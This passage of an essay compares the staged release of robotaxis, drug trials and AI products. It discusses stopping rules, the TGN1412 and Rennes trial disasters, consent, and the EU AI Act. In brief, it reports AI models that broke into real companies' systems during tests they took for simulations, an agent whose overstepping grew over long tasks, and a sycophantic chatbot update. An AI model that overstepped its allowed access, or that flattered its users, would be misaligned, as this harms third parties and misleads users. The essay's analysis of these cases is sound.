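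This helps Waymo because the company doesn't need to argue that early harm will prevent greater harm later. If its cars are already much safer, each trip that replaces human driving lowers the risk now. In the Stanford interview, Mawakana said that "safe enough isn't good enough" and that the company's results had changed the question to whether saving lives is urgent. That is a fair response to the evidence if the trips replace human driving. Robotaxis also travel empty between passengers, and some of those passengers would otherwise have taken a bus. But with an 82% lower injury rate, the cars could drive five times as many miles as the human-driven trips they replaced and still cause fewer injury crashes.

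### Koopman's objections

Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University who has worked on automated vehicle safety for decades, has long argued that being safer than the average driver is not enough. He thinks companies claim success too early, because deaths are so rare that it takes a very long driving record to show a reduction. The figures above support him on deaths, although Waymo's results for serious injuries make it likely that deaths will fall too.

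Koopman also objects that an average can hide a shift of risk from one group to another. Total deaths might fall, for example, if automated cars saved many drunk drivers but killed more sober pedestrians. Waymo's data do not show such a shift. Its cars had 93% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 86% fewer that injured cyclists. The mix of crashes has changed, though. Front-to-rear collisions would make up about a sixth of human drivers' injury crashes, but they make up nearly half of Waymo's. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's cars rarely ran into the vehicle ahead, so in most of these collisions another driver probably hit the Waymo from behind.

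Even when every group is safer, some of the people hurt will be people who would otherwise have been unharmed. In the example of the slightly safer cars, the 333 who died would include some who were not among the original 370, because a human driver would not have hit them. Whether it is fair to impose that risk on them is a separate question from how many people die in total.

Koopman's objection about negligence seems to me the strongest. A person with 30 years of safe driving who speeds past a stopped school bus still gets a ticket, and the clean record is no defence. Koopman argues that a computer driver should have the same duty of care on each occasion. Yet Futurism reports that Waymo received no citation when one of its cars passed a stopped bus that was unloading children in Atlanta, an offence that normally brings a $1,000 fine and a court hearing.

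Defenders of the cars reply that the public holds them to a higher standard than human drivers. In GHSA's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often*, Jonathan Adkins, who heads an association of state highway safety offices, complained that people had expected automated vehicles to be flawless while "quietly accepting" the deaths that human drivers cause. That is a good reason not to ban a car for being imperfect, but it doesn't justify leaving a known fault unrepaired, because fixing how a car behaves around school buses would not require taking safer cars off the road for years.

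Waymo accepts part of Koopman's view. It states that its comparison with human drivers is not meant to establish what level of safety is reasonable, and that it decides this before each release through a separate safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the remaining risk is acceptable. It also tests its software against a model of a sober driver whose eyes are on the hazard, a higher standard than the average driver. But outsiders can check the crash comparison much more easily than the release decision.

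### Language models have no such benchmark

Developers of language models sometimes also argue that their systems do less harm than the people or habits they replace. Waymo can support this argument because companies must report crashes, police record human drivers' crashes, and both can be measured per mile. None of the language-model previews described earlier came with such a comparison.

OpenAI already counts how often its models give disallowed replies about self-harm, which is part of the evidence it would need. But this count doesn't measure injuries, and most such replies may have no effect while a few do great damage. There is also no record of how often friends, online forums or tired doctors give equally bad advice to people in the same state of mind.

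It is harder to decide what the model replaces. A robotaxi ride usually replaces another way of making the same trip. A conversation with a chatbot at two in the morning might replace a call to a helpline, an hour of searching the web or a night's sleep, and the model could be safer than one of these and more dangerous than another. Companies could make progress with narrower tasks. A firm that sells an email agent could give the same inboxes to human assistants and give users at least one comparison by counting how often the agent and the assistants each delete something they should have kept or send a private file to the wrong person.

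## How drug trials prepare for the first harm

A firm that counts how often its email agent sends a file to the wrong person must also decide how many such mistakes would make it stop. Drug developers make that decision before a first-in-human trial, the first test of a drug in people. The participants are usually a few paid, healthy volunteers. They have no illness for the drug to treat, so the Royal Statistical Society's *Report of the Working Party on Statistical Issues in First-in-Man studies* (2007) concludes that the risk to them must be minimal. The risk can't be reduced to zero, so the company sponsoring the trial plans for a bad reaction before anyone takes a dose.

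### From animals to the first volunteer

Under the European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on strategies to identify and mitigate risks* (2017), developers in the European Union should first give animals rising doses to find the highest one that causes no visible harm. They also have to explain why the species they chose is a good model for people, for example because the drug binds equally well to the same molecule in both. This is hard to show for a drug that acts mainly on human targets, so the agency encourages tests on human cells too.

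Developers can set the first human dose in two ways. They can convert the highest dose that was harmless in animals to its human equivalent and divide by a safety factor, which should be larger for a new kind of drug or one with lasting effects. Or they can estimate the smallest dose likely to have any effect in a person, known as the minimal anticipated biological effect level. Dividing an animal dose is safe only if animals react much as people do. For a drug that barely affects animals, estimating the smallest active dose can give a far lower starting dose.

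Even at this dose, only one volunteer, called the sentinel, normally receives the drug at first. Trial staff watch the sentinel for a period that depends on how the drug behaves in the body, then review the results before treating the rest of the group, or cohort. If the drug goes into a vein, the agency suggests a slow infusion, because staff can stop it partway.

A new cohort takes a higher dose only after the investigators have reviewed the results from the previous cohort. The protocol, the trial's written plan, sets the largest permitted dose increase and a maximum exposure. Investigators can extend a review beyond the planned time, but they need a formal amendment to the protocol to shorten it.

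This procedure is good at catching common, quick harms. If a drug injures everyone who takes it, only the sentinel is hurt. If it injures one person in ten, the chance that at least one of six people on the drug is injured is 47%, since $1-0.9^6 = 0.47$. If it injures one in a thousand, the chance is 0.6%, and the developer will have to find the problem in later, larger trials.

### When to stop, and who has to know

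A stopping rule is a condition, fixed in advance, under which a trial must pause or end. For healthy volunteers, the European agency recommends that dosing stop immediately after one serious adverse reaction, or after severe reactions in two members of a cohort. A reaction is serious if, for instance, it endangers life or puts someone in hospital, and severe if it prevents normal daily activities. Both kinds of reaction count if the drug may have caused them, even without proof.

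The protocol also has to state whether a stop is final or temporary, and what would allow the trial to restart. To restart on other terms, the investigators again need an amendment. They may not repeat a dose that stopped escalation, but they may try a lower one.

The national regulator and an independent ethics committee review the protocol before the trial begins. During the trial, a safety group must write down its conclusions before each step, and the agency suggests including experts from outside the study. The sponsor must report serious unexpected reactions to the regulator and the ethics committee, and should tell the other volunteers about a serious reaction before their next dose. The clinic needs resuscitation equipment, trained staff and an agreement with a nearby intensive care unit.

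### TGN1412: six men in an hour

On March 13, 2006, six healthy men received an antibody called TGN1412 and two others received a placebo at a private research unit on the site of Northwick Park Hospital in London. TeGenero, the drug's developer, hoped to treat autoimmune diseases and a blood cancer by stimulating T cells, which are white blood cells that help direct the immune system. Parexel, a contract research company, ran the trial.

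TeGenero based the first dose on tests in monkeys, which had tolerated 50 milligrams per kilogram. The men received 0.1 milligrams per kilogram, a 500th of that. But in *The Continuing History of the Safety of Medicines*, a presentation for the British drug regulator, Breckenridge (2006) put the smallest dose likely to have an effect in people at 0.005 milligrams per kilogram, a 20th of what the men received. One man who weighed 84 kilograms received 8.4 milligrams instead of about 0.4.

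Staff treated the eight men ten minutes apart, starting at 8 a.m., and the last of the six who got the drug received it at 9. The doctors who later cared for them report in *Cytokine Storm in a Phase 1 Trial* (Suntharalingam, Perry and colleagues, 2006) that the earliest headache began 50 minutes after an infusion, and that all six men had back pain within 95 minutes. Staff could therefore have spared one or two men at most by responding to the first symptom, whereas waiting two hours after treating the first man would have spared five.

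The men's immune systems had released large amounts of signalling proteins, a reaction called a cytokine storm. Within 16 hours all six were critically ill, with failing kidneys and damaged lungs. They all survived and spent between 4 and 21 days in intensive care, but one lost his toes and some of his fingers, according to the NZ Herald.

The dosing error was partly an honest mistake. NIBSC, a British laboratory that tests biological medicines, later found a subtle difference between the white blood cells of monkeys and humans, and concluded that monkey studies of this drug would never have predicted the reaction. The choice of dose looks like what Downer calls an epistemic accident, because TeGenero had relied on a reasonable belief that proved false.

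The ten-minute interval between doses is much harder to excuse. The Royal Statistical Society found that an immunologist, writing on TeGenero's notepaper, had told the ethics committee that a cytokine reaction was unlikely but could not be ruled out. The immunologist also promised close monitoring of the men's cytokine levels, but under the protocol their blood samples went to a laboratory elsewhere, and the results came too late to help. TeGenero thought the reaction unlikely, so this was not an expected failure, but it knew of the danger and could have guarded against it by waiting longer between doses.

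Independent reviewers did not catch the problem. The regulator's medical assessor did not question the interval between doses or the plan for treating a cytokine reaction. The ethics committee asked sensible questions about payments, infections and the wording of the information sheet, but not about why eight people would be dosed so quickly. The regulator later reported that nobody had made a mistake in producing or administering the drug. The staff had followed the approved dosing plan, but that plan was unsafe. The Scientist's *Drug effect blamed in UK trial* notes that the regulator did fault Parexel for having no formal arrangement for round-the-clock medical cover.

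TeGenero filed for insolvency that July, saying the trial had made it impossible to attract investment, according to Outsourcing-Pharma's *Northwick trial tragedy* (2007). Injuring volunteers can thus bankrupt the company that promised to compensate them. The Royal Statistical Society recommended that every healthy volunteer in such trials be insured, which would protect their compensation if the sponsor went bankrupt.

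It was difficult to say how unusual the disaster was. In the following days, interviewees on British radio stressed that serious harm in first-in-human trials was rare. The FDA, the American drug regulator, has credited early trials with "a long history of safety" and called TGN1412 the one glaring failure. But the Royal Statistical Society objected that the reassurances in 2006 rested mainly on trials of chemical drugs, while TGN1412 was a new kind of antibody. The British regulator's review of its approvals since May 2004 covered just 40 first-in-human trials of antibodies. Even if all 40 had passed without a disaster, the true rate could still have been as high as one in 13 by the formula for clean tests. The Society wanted regulators to pool their data on serious reactions so that the next sponsor could estimate the risk more accurately.

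### BIA 10-2474: a sixth dose the next morning

In January 2016, a first-in-human trial in Rennes, France, killed one man and put five other volunteers in hospital (*EMA publishes revised guidelines to reduce risk in first-in-human clinical trials*, The Pharmaceutical Journal). Biotrial, a French research company, ran the trial for the Portuguese company Bial to test BIA 10-2474, a drug meant to block an enzyme that breaks down one of the body's own cannabis-like substances. Most of what follows comes from the official inquiry's report, *Enquête sur des incidents graves* (d'Autume and Duhamel, 2016).

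For the fifth cohort of volunteers taking repeated doses, Bial and Biotrial raised the dose from 20 to 50 milligrams without measurements of how the drug had built up in the 20-milligram group. They also did not know whether the drug's level in the body rose in proportion to the dose. If it rose faster, the 50-milligram group's exposure would be more than 2.5 times that of the 20-milligram group. The protocol did not provide for dosing a sentinel volunteer before the rest of this cohort.

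The protocol had a poor stopping rule. Bial and Biotrial would suspend escalation if at least half of a cohort had severe reactions. In a cohort of eight with two people on placebo, that would mean four of the six taking the drug. The protocol set no threshold for serious reactions, which are more dangerous than severe ones, and no conditions for stopping within a cohort.

On Sunday, January 10, one volunteer fell ill. A doctor saw him four times that day, and he went to hospital promptly once his symptoms became serious. Biotrial acknowledged at the time that the drug might be responsible. The next morning, more than ten hours after he was admitted, its staff gave the other volunteers their sixth dose on schedule. They had not asked the hospital about him, so they did not know his condition had worsened overnight. Biotrial stopped the trial that afternoon, according to Le Quotidien du Pharmacien's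 *Essai clinique trois manquements majeurs*.

d'Autume and Duhamel identified three major failings. Biotrial had not sought news of the sick man and had not suspended dosing. It had not told the other volunteers about his condition or asked whether they still wanted to take part, although their consent form promised them any important new information. And Bial and Biotrial did not inform the health authority until Thursday, although the inspectors admitted that the rules on reporting were unclear.

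The inspectors also concluded that the protocol complied with regulations and followed usual practice but did not protect the volunteers well enough. Unlike Arizona's officials with Uber, the French regulator had studied Bial's application and asked several times for more information, but it did not comment on the dose steps.

### What Europe changed

After the London trial, the British regulator looked for other trials with similar risks. It found six that had not yet started, and all six sponsors agreed to suspend their plans until experts had advised on them, according to the Royal Statistical Society. In December, an expert group led by Gordon Duff, a professor of molecular medicine, recommended cautious starting doses and "an appropriate period of observation between dosing", as quoted in Pharmaceutical Technology. The European agency's first guideline on the subject, issued in 2007,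 introduced the minimal effect level as a basis for the first dose and advised treating one volunteer in each cohort before the rest.

Yet nine years later Bial gave its 50-milligram dose without a sentinel. The inspectors explain that European and other recommendations allowed sponsors to vary their precautions with the risk they expected. Bial did not expect much risk, and the French regulator did not disagree. TeGenero had also considered its risk low. If a precaution depends on someone first recognizing the danger, it will be missing when they fail to do so.

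The Rennes trial led to the 2017 revision, according to The Pharmaceutical Journal, and the revision closed much of this gap. The agency now expects a sentinel in every cohort, for both single and repeated doses, and a sponsor must justify omitting one. It also expects sponsors to stop after a single serious reaction. Under that rule, Biotrial would have had to stop when the first volunteer went to hospital, and the others would not have taken a sixth dose, though nobody knows how much that would have helped them after five.

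Both disasters support part of OpenAI's argument for learning from use. Regulators learned something from each that animal tests had not shown, and the European agency could tighten its rules after Rennes before anyone had fully explained why the drug was toxic. But six people on the drug were enough each time. The changes also applied to the whole industry, whereas most of the changes after the Tempe crash were limited to Uber.

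### The case for treating software like a drug

Millar and Heppner propose applying three principles from medical research to robots and AI systems that endanger people's physical or mental health: obtaining informed consent, providing a standard of care, and reporting adverse events. Whether anyone can give informed consent to a test on a public road needs separate discussion, but the other two principles can be checked against cases already described.

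The standard of care is the best treatment already available. With few exceptions, medical researchers may not withhold it from patients to try something new. Millar and Heppner regard Volvo's automatic braking as the standard of care in Uber's test car, and argue that Uber should not have taken it away from the people around the car. Uber's technical reason for doing so would not justify withholding treatment in a medical trial. Researchers would have to postpone the trial until they could give the new treatment alongside the old one.

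The principle is harder to apply to a chatbot that doesn't replace anything in particular. But for an update to an existing model, such as the sycophantic version of GPT-4o, the previous version is an obvious standard of care.

Adverse event reporting would fill gaps in several of the earlier cases. Millar and Heppner suggest that companies publish their systems' side effects, and that an industry agree on a level of harm at which testing must stop. A drug sponsor must also set up a channel for such reports before the trial begins. The early complaint about Bing's chatbot seems to have had no such channel.

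The philosopher Moti Mizrahi asks for more than Millar and Heppner, who do not want randomized trials of software or onerous testing before every release. In *Don’t let tech companies use us as guinea pigs*, published in The Hill, he imagines a drug firm, XPharma, announcing that "gradual iterative deployment" is the best way to deal with the dangers of its drug, and that people should start taking it now to get a feel for the future. He argues that nobody would accept this and that technology companies should likewise have to test their products on informed volunteers in a controlled setting before selling them to everyone.

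The satire is effective but slightly misdirected. Drug developers do release a drug gradually, learning from each cohort before raising the dose. XPharma lacks everything that makes this tolerable: a small first group, a limit on the dose, and a result that would make it stop. Mizrahi is right that releasing a product repeatedly does not make it safer, but his objection applies much less to a firm that runs a real staged rollout than to one without such limits.

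### Where the comparison breaks down

A software company can withdraw its product, while a doctor can't take a drug back out of someone's blood. But the speed of a withdrawal counts for less when exposure is very large. If a chatbot fails harmfully in 5 of every 100,000 conversations and has 10 million conversations a day, it will cause 500 failures each day until the company notices and withdraws it. With 10,000 conversations a day, it would cause one failure every two days. Fast withdrawal is therefore useful alongside a small first group, but a bad substitute for one. It also makes stopping rules easier to follow, because a needless pause in a software rollout may last a day, while in a drug trial it could waste a cohort.

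Stopping a trial can also come too late when harm builds up unseen. *TGN1412* (Attarwala, 2010) describes an American trial of fialuridine, a drug for hepatitis B. Forty-three patients had taken the drug for two or four weeks without apparent liver damage. In the thirteenth week of a longer trial, one patient's liver suddenly began to fail, and the researchers ended treatment for every patient. Patients continued to fall ill after the last dose, and five died. Software may also have slow effects like this. For example, people might come to depend emotionally on a chatbot, and withdrawing it would not end their dependence.

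A language model also differs from a drug in having no single dose or use. A drug trial tests one substance for a few purposes, but people use the same chatbot to write wedding speeches and to discuss suicide. Developers can still limit other quantities that affect the danger. Microsoft capped the number of questions in a Bing chat, and Uber capped its cars' speed when it resumed testing. The developer of an agent could limit how many accounts it connects to or how long it works unattended. In OpenAI's tests of Dots, overstepping became more common as tasks accumulated, which resembled the effect of repeated doses.

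Chatbots have so many uses that their harms are harder to list in advance. Drug trials offer a partial answer, which is to define the worst category of harm by what happens to the person. A volunteer who has to go to hospital has had a serious reaction, whether or not anyone predicted the symptom. A chatbot company could likewise count every credible report that a user suffered grave harm after a conversation, whatever the topic.

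Drug regulation is also slow and expensive. When the European agency consulted on its first guideline, a group of clinical pharmacologists warned that labelling a product "high risk" would lead to many extra studies and approvals, according to the agency's summary of the replies (European Medicines Agency, 2007). If AI developers had to do the same for each update, they might release fewer repairs as well as fewer faults. But most of the precautions that would have helped in London and Rennes were quick. Waiting for the first man's reaction would have taken a morning, and telephoning the hospital would have taken minutes.

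Delay can also hurt people. Millar and Heppner admire researchers for keeping to their principles during the COVID-19 pandemic, although this slowed the release of vaccines. A critic could reply that people died while waiting for those vaccines. The French inspectors also wanted to protect volunteers without holding up research that might help future patients. The objection to delay is stronger when there is more evidence of a benefit, so it has more force for Waymo's cars today than for a drug that nobody has taken yet, or for Uber's test cars in 2018. If the preview of a browser agent had been delayed a few more weeks, users would mostly have lost some convenience.

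### A stopping rule for an email agent and a test car

The stopping rule is probably the most useful part of drug trials to copy, since a company can write one without a regulator's help. Suppose a firm plans to give an email agent to 5,000 people for four weeks, and they will give it a million tasks in total. The firm forecasts from its tests that the agent will send private material to the wrong person once in 200,000 tasks, or five times in all. The firm needs to choose how many incidents it will allow before it stops the beta.

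If incidents occur independently and the expected number is $\mu$, the chance of at least $k$ of them is

$$P(X \ge k) = 1 - \sum_{i=0}^{k-1} \frac{e^{-\mu}\mu^i}{i!}$$

The firm can use this to compare thresholds. With a low threshold, it may stop a rollout that is going as planned, and with a high one, it may miss an agent that is more dangerous than forecast.

| Stop at | Chance of stopping if the forecast is right | If the true rate is double | If the true rate is triple |
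|---|---|---|---|
| 8 incidents | 13% | 78% | 98% |
| 10 incidents | 3% | 54% | 93% |
| 12 incidents | 0.5% | 30% | 82% |

A drug developer might hesitate to accept a 13% chance of halting a sound trial. The software firm can accept it more easily, because it can resume the beta the next day if it finds nothing wrong, so I would choose eight. The ease of withdrawing software is in this respect a reason to be stricter than drug developers, although software makers cite it as a reason to be less strict.

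The rule works only if the firm hears about the incidents. With a threshold of ten, the rule has a 93% chance of catching a tripled incident rate if users report every incident, but only a 22% chance if they report half. The firm should therefore look for misdirected emails itself, for example by asking a random sample of users to check what the agent sent.

Waiting for test cars to collide would be a mistake, because one collision may be fatal. The company can instead count failures of supervision, such as a driver using a phone. Uber had no formal safety plan and rarely looked for such failures. Suppose a company's case for testing with one person per car assumes that drivers use their phones on no more than 1% of shifts. Each month it reviews recordings of 200 randomly chosen shifts, and it commits to putting a second person back in every car if six or more show a driver on the phone.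 If the assumption is right, there is less than a 2% chance of reaching that threshold in a given month. If drivers use their phones on 5% of shifts, the first month's review has a 94% chance of finding six or more.

Both firms also need the other parts of a medical stopping rule:

| Part of the rule | Drug trial | Email agent | Test car |
|---|---|---|---|
| One event that stops everything | A serious reaction | A user suffers a grave or irreversible loss | The car injures anyone |
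| A count that stops the current stage | Two severe reactions in a cohort | Eight misdirected private messages | Six of 200 shifts with a driver on the phone |
| A limit on exposure | A maximum level of the drug in the body | Number of users, connected accounts and unattended hours | Speed, type of road and number of cars |
| Standard of proof | A possible link to the drug | A possible link to the agent | A possible link to the software or the supervision |
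| Condition for restarting | A review under terms set in advance, or an approved amendment | The firm has found the cause and tested the repair | The same, on a closed track first |

Someone must also have the authority to apply the stopping rule. In the Rennes trial, Bial and Biotrial jointly decided on each dose increase, and both had a stake in finishing the trial. A software firm could give the decision to someone whose pay does not depend on the launch date and publish the thresholds before the rollout. Outsiders could then check whether the firm followed them after, say, an eighth misdirected email.

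## Who bears the risk and who agreed to it

A stopping rule limits how much harm a beta can do, but it does not determine who suffers that harm. If an email agent forwards a family's medical letters to a stranger, it exposes the illness of the user's sister, even though only the user accepted any terms.

Medical researchers deal with this problem mainly through informed consent, meaning voluntary agreement by a competent person who understands the risk and can refuse or withdraw. Few people exposed to a public beta meet all of these conditions, and the reasons vary.

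### Employees who test

Employees often know more about a system's faults than anyone else it might harm. But their agreement to a test is not entirely free, because refusing may mean losing pay or their manager's goodwill. Under the Declaration of Helsinki, the World Medical Association's code for research on people, when a patient depends on the doctor running a trial, someone outside that relationship should ask for the patient's consent. An employer could likewise let staff decline a particular test through someone other than their manager, without losing pay.

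Wages can fairly compensate workers such as test pilots for dangers they know about, but paying a worker doesn't secure the consent of other people the work endangers. Rafaela Vasquez accepted some risk to herself when she became a safety driver, but she couldn't accept any on behalf of Elaine Herzberg, whom her test car killed. Vasquez also turned out to bear a legal risk; she was the only person prosecutors charged. The firm should tell testers which safeguards it has switched off before they agree to a job in which they may have to answer in court for a machine's mistakes.

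### Tesla owners and everyone else on the road

Tesla used its customers as testers when it sent owners version 9 of the Full Self-Driving beta in 2021. Despite its name, the software needed constant supervision, but it could now handle intersections and city streets. Consumer Reports' *Tesla’s ‘Full Self-Driving’ Beta Software Used on Public Roads Lacks Safeguards* describes videos from owners in which cars missed turns, scraped against bushes and headed towards parked cars.

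The Tesla owners met most of the conditions for informed consent, since they had chosen the feature and could stop using it at any time. It is less clear how well they understood the risk. Elon Musk, the company's chief executive, told them that there would be "unknown issues, so please be paranoid". The warning was candid, but it didn't include a failure rate or describe where the system was weakest. Jake Fisher, who ran Consumer Reports' car testing, said that customers were "simply paying to be test engineers" without adequate protection.

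People outside the car met none of the conditions. Bryan Reimer, who studies vehicle automation at MIT, pointed out that cyclists, pedestrians and other drivers did not know a test vehicle was nearby and "have not consented to take on this risk". An owner who has accepted Tesla's terms might pass 300 such people on one drive.

Tesla did not comment to Consumer Reports, but it could reasonably argue that every driver endangers strangers who never agreed to it, and that nobody asks pedestrians for permission before a teenager's first lesson, even though learners are more dangerous. This comparison works only if owners supervise the software about as well as instructors supervise learners. Instructors always expect mistakes, but owners get used to a system that mostly works, as Uber's safety drivers did, and have not been trained to stay alert despite that.

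Tesla's competitors tested more carefully. Argo AI, Cruise and Waymo told Consumer Reports that they limited their tests to private tracks or used trained safety drivers. PAVE, an industry group, called it "dangerous" to have untrained consumers validate beta software on public roads, though it was not neutral, since its members have included Tesla's rivals. Fisher suggested a modest remedy, which was for Tesla to use cameras inside its cars to check in real time that drivers were watching the road. Some new Teslas already had such cameras switched on. This remedy meets the standard for availability used earlier, because Tesla would still have had a beta worth running.

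### Children and people in crisis

Adam Raine was 16 when he died by suicide in the spring of 2025. In August his parents sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had isolated him from his family and become his "suicide coach" (Bloomberg Government, *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*, 2025). They also allege that OpenAI's systems detected how serious his conversations had become but did not end them (Fortune, 2025).

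OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the suicide of a teenager who had used it. In a court filing described in Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Pushes Back In Teen Suicide Lawsuit*, the company said that he had shown risk factors for years before he used ChatGPT, and that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. It also relied on its terms of use, arguing that his use was unauthorized because of his age and that the terms say use of ChatGPT is "at your sole risk".

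Medical researchers generally need a parent's permission to enrol a child in a study, and the child's assent as well if the child is old enough. A chatbot company can write the same requirement into its terms, but if it does not check users' ages, the rule protects few children and mainly helps the company defend itself after someone has been hurt. Eight American states that sued OpenAI in October 2026 object to the 12+ and 13+ age ratings the company claimed for its app, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). A company that rates its app as suitable for 13-year-olds can expect 16-year-olds to use it.

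Adults in crisis pose a harder problem because most of them were competent when they signed up. Someone may accept the terms to plan a holiday, then return two years later unable to judge whether the chatbot's advice is making things worse. Researchers can check a volunteer's condition again during a trial, but a chatbot company has to rely on signs in the conversation, as OpenAI does. In October 2025 it reported that about 0.15% of weekly users had conversations with explicit indicators of possible suicidal planning or intent. It then had 800 million weekly users, so that is about 1.2 million people a week.

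OpenAI can't treat people in crisis as a rare exception. Shutting them out may not help them, since some may have nobody else to talk to at the time. But once a company's own systems have flagged a user as in danger, the company can no longer rely on the agreement the user gave before the crisis.

### Companies that a test broke into

A firm can harm bystanders before it releases anything. In the summer of 2026, several AI companies disclosed that models had entered real companies' systems during testing. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four such cases. The test instructions described a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the internet, and the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. CNN and The Indian Express reported similar break-ins by models from Meta and Google.

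Human security testers normally get the owner's written permission before they attack a system, which is a workable form of consent. The companies whose systems the models entered never had the chance to give or refuse it. They were not users or subscribers and had no reason to know that a test was under way.

Restricting who could use these systems did not contain them, and the same was true of OpenAI's long-running model. A developer also has to limit what a system can reach, and check those limits before each test. The eight states' complaints against OpenAI cite the company's admissions about an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Iowa also brought a separate count over OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents.

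### Why not everyone can have a veto

In *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology*, van de Poel (2015) explains why asking everyone at risk for consent does not work for most technologies. A firm may be unable to identify all of those people. Even if it could, requiring each person's agreement would let a single objector block a technology, however much everyone else stood to gain, a point he credits to the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson. Under such a rule, one pedestrian who refused to share the road with test cars could stop the whole test, whereas a drug trial can go ahead without a volunteer who refuses.

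Van de Poel also doubts that consent to an experimental technology can be properly informed, because some of its risks are unknown. A failure that a firm expects is a known risk, so this argument does not excuse the firm from disclosing it.

Firms and governments therefore rely on substitutes for individual consent, most commonly terms of service. These at least leave competent adults free to take risks for themselves, but few people read them, and the product keeps changing after users agree. Someone who agreed to use ChatGPT in January 2025 had not agreed to the sycophantic version released in April. Drug trial participants can expect investigators to tell them about important new information and ask whether they want to continue, whereas software users may get an update without being told or asked.

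Hypothetical consent is an appeal to what reasonable people would have agreed to if someone had asked them. It covers bystanders, but the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin objected that a hypothetical contract is no contract at all. A man who would gladly have lent his car can still complain if his neighbour takes it without asking. Appealing to hypothetical consent amounts to arguing that the risk is reasonable, and a firm should have to make that argument openly, with the figures.

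In one variation, a real group consents on behalf of everyone else. The engineering ethicists Mike Martin and Roland Schinzinger proposed publishing what a rational person would need to know, then seeking consent from a group whose interests and exposure to the risk are similar to those of the people it represents. Van de Poel asks whether that group must be unanimous. If it must, each member still has a veto, but if a majority is enough, the minority has not consented.

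Permission from an elected government avoids the veto and gives the public someone to hold responsible. It deserves respect when officials have examined the risk, which Arizona's officials had not done before Uber's fatal crash. Even then, the government that gives permission may not answer to the people most exposed to the risk. An article in The Conversation described American states removing barriers to driverless cars while cities and citizens had little say. In San Francisco, the local transport authority objected when Cruise wanted to run more driverless cars in the busiest part of the city. Cruise's cars had blocked fire trucks, and firefighters once had to smash a windscreen to make one stop. In August 2023 a state commission approved a wider service over the city's objections, and less than two months later a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian.

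Majority approval also doesn't protect the person who gets hurt. Waymo's co-chief executive may be right that society will accept a death, but the victim could still have had every reason to refuse the risk. Van de Poel calls for approval by democratically legitimate bodies but warns that this may become a tyranny of the majority. He adds that the people exposed should be able to influence the experiment and leave it, and should get a fair share of its benefits.

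### Community consultation in emergency medicine

American drug regulation contains the most developed example of research without individual consent. A rule known as 21 CFR 50.24, which the FDA adopted in 1996, allows some trials on patients who can't be asked, such as an unconscious person after a car crash. The conditions are strict:

- The patient's life is in danger, and existing treatments are unproven or unsatisfactory.
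- The patient can't consent, and the treatment has to start before anyone could reach a legal representative.
- The investigators have no reasonable way to identify future participants and ask them beforehand.
- Taking part offers the patient a prospect of direct benefit.
- The researchers could not practicably carry out the trial otherwise.

Researchers must also consult representatives of the communities where the trial will run, publish its risks and expected benefits before it starts, and set up an independent committee to monitor the data. They must try to contact a relative who could object, and later tell the patient or family that the patient can leave the trial.

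Consultation gives local people a chance to raise problems that the researchers missed, but it seldom gives them the power to refuse, which is its main weakness. In an American trial of a blood substitute called PolyHeme, which began in 2003, people could opt out by wearing a special bracelet, but they had to hear about the trial first and then wear the bracelet every day in case they had an accident. People who attend public meetings may also have little in common with the patients who are later enrolled.

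The emergency exception supports skipping consent only when consent is impossible to obtain and the person who bears the risk also stands to gain from it. An unconscious patient meets both conditions, since she needs treatment urgently and may live because of the trial. A firm testing cars might claim that its position is similar because it can't stop every pedestrian to ask for consent, but it would still fail the second condition, because a pedestrian like Herzberg was in no danger until the test car arrived.

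Compensating victims afterward is another substitute. A fund that paid them without requiring proof of fault would help them quickly and give the firm a reason to prevent injuries. But money can't restore a life, and a wealthy firm might treat the payments as a fee for doing as it likes. A small firm might have nothing left to pay, as TeGenero's insolvency showed. Compensation is best seen as something a firm owes in addition to taking care.

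### When Europe requires consent to a test

The European Union's AI Act has its own consent rule for testing AI outside the laboratory. Article 60 lets developers test high-risk systems in real conditions before they go on the market. The developer must submit a plan to a national authority, which has 30 days to answer. If the authority doesn't answer, the plan counts as approved, unless national law rules out approval by silence. A test can last six months and may be extended for another six.

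Article 60 of the EU AI Act also requires the informed consent of the people taking part, except where asking for it would make a law-enforcement test impossible. Recital 141 cites the possible consequences of such testing for individuals as the reason. Article 61 lists what participants must be told: the purpose and length of the test, whom to contact, how to have the system's decisions reversed or disregarded, and their right to refuse or leave at any time without giving a reason. The developer must document their consent and give them a copy.

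Article 61 requires developers to tell participants about any "possible inconvenience", but it does not expressly mention the risk of injury or how often the system fails. A developer could apparently comply without disclosing the failure rate, the figure participants would most need.

The AI Act's testing rules have applied since August 2, 2026, but that date needs checking because the Act was amended days earlier. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that an amending regulation took effect on July 27 and delayed key obligations for high-risk systems. But Digital Policy Alert's *AI Act including real-world testing and conformity assessment provisions* lists the testing framework as applicable from August 2, the original date.

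An ordinary public preview almost certainly falls outside the consent rule. Under the Act, the rule covers only temporary testing that does not amount to placing a system on the market, and a company places a system on the market when it first supplies it as part of its business, even for free. A preview that thousands of subscribers can use is therefore legally a product on the market, even if the company calls it a preview. The rule also applies only to high-risk systems, such as software for screening job applicants, and, since the amendment, to certain regulated products. A general chatbot or browser agent does not normally fall into either category.

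Test cars come under a different provision of the EU AI Act, Article 60a, which the amendment added. It lets member states create their own frameworks for testing AI in another group of products, which includes motor vehicles. The Act defines a subject of testing as a person who participates in it. A pedestrian crossing the road hardly participates, so the consent rule would probably not have protected someone like Herzberg even if it had covered cars.

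The rule would probably not have covered the security tests that went wrong in 2026 either. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the Act still exempts testing before a system reaches the market. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but the developers believed they were running simulations.

### Fair terms for imposing a risk

If neither universal consent nor any of its substitutes is fully satisfactory, the question becomes when a firm may impose a risk on people who have not agreed to it. Van de Poel treats the introduction of a new technology as an experiment on society. Philosophical Disquisitions (2016), a blog that discusses his work, illustrates the idea with the iPhone, which reached the public without the years of trials that a cancer drug would have needed. He derives 16 conditions from the principles of medical ethics:

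| Principle | What a responsible experiment needs |
|---|---|
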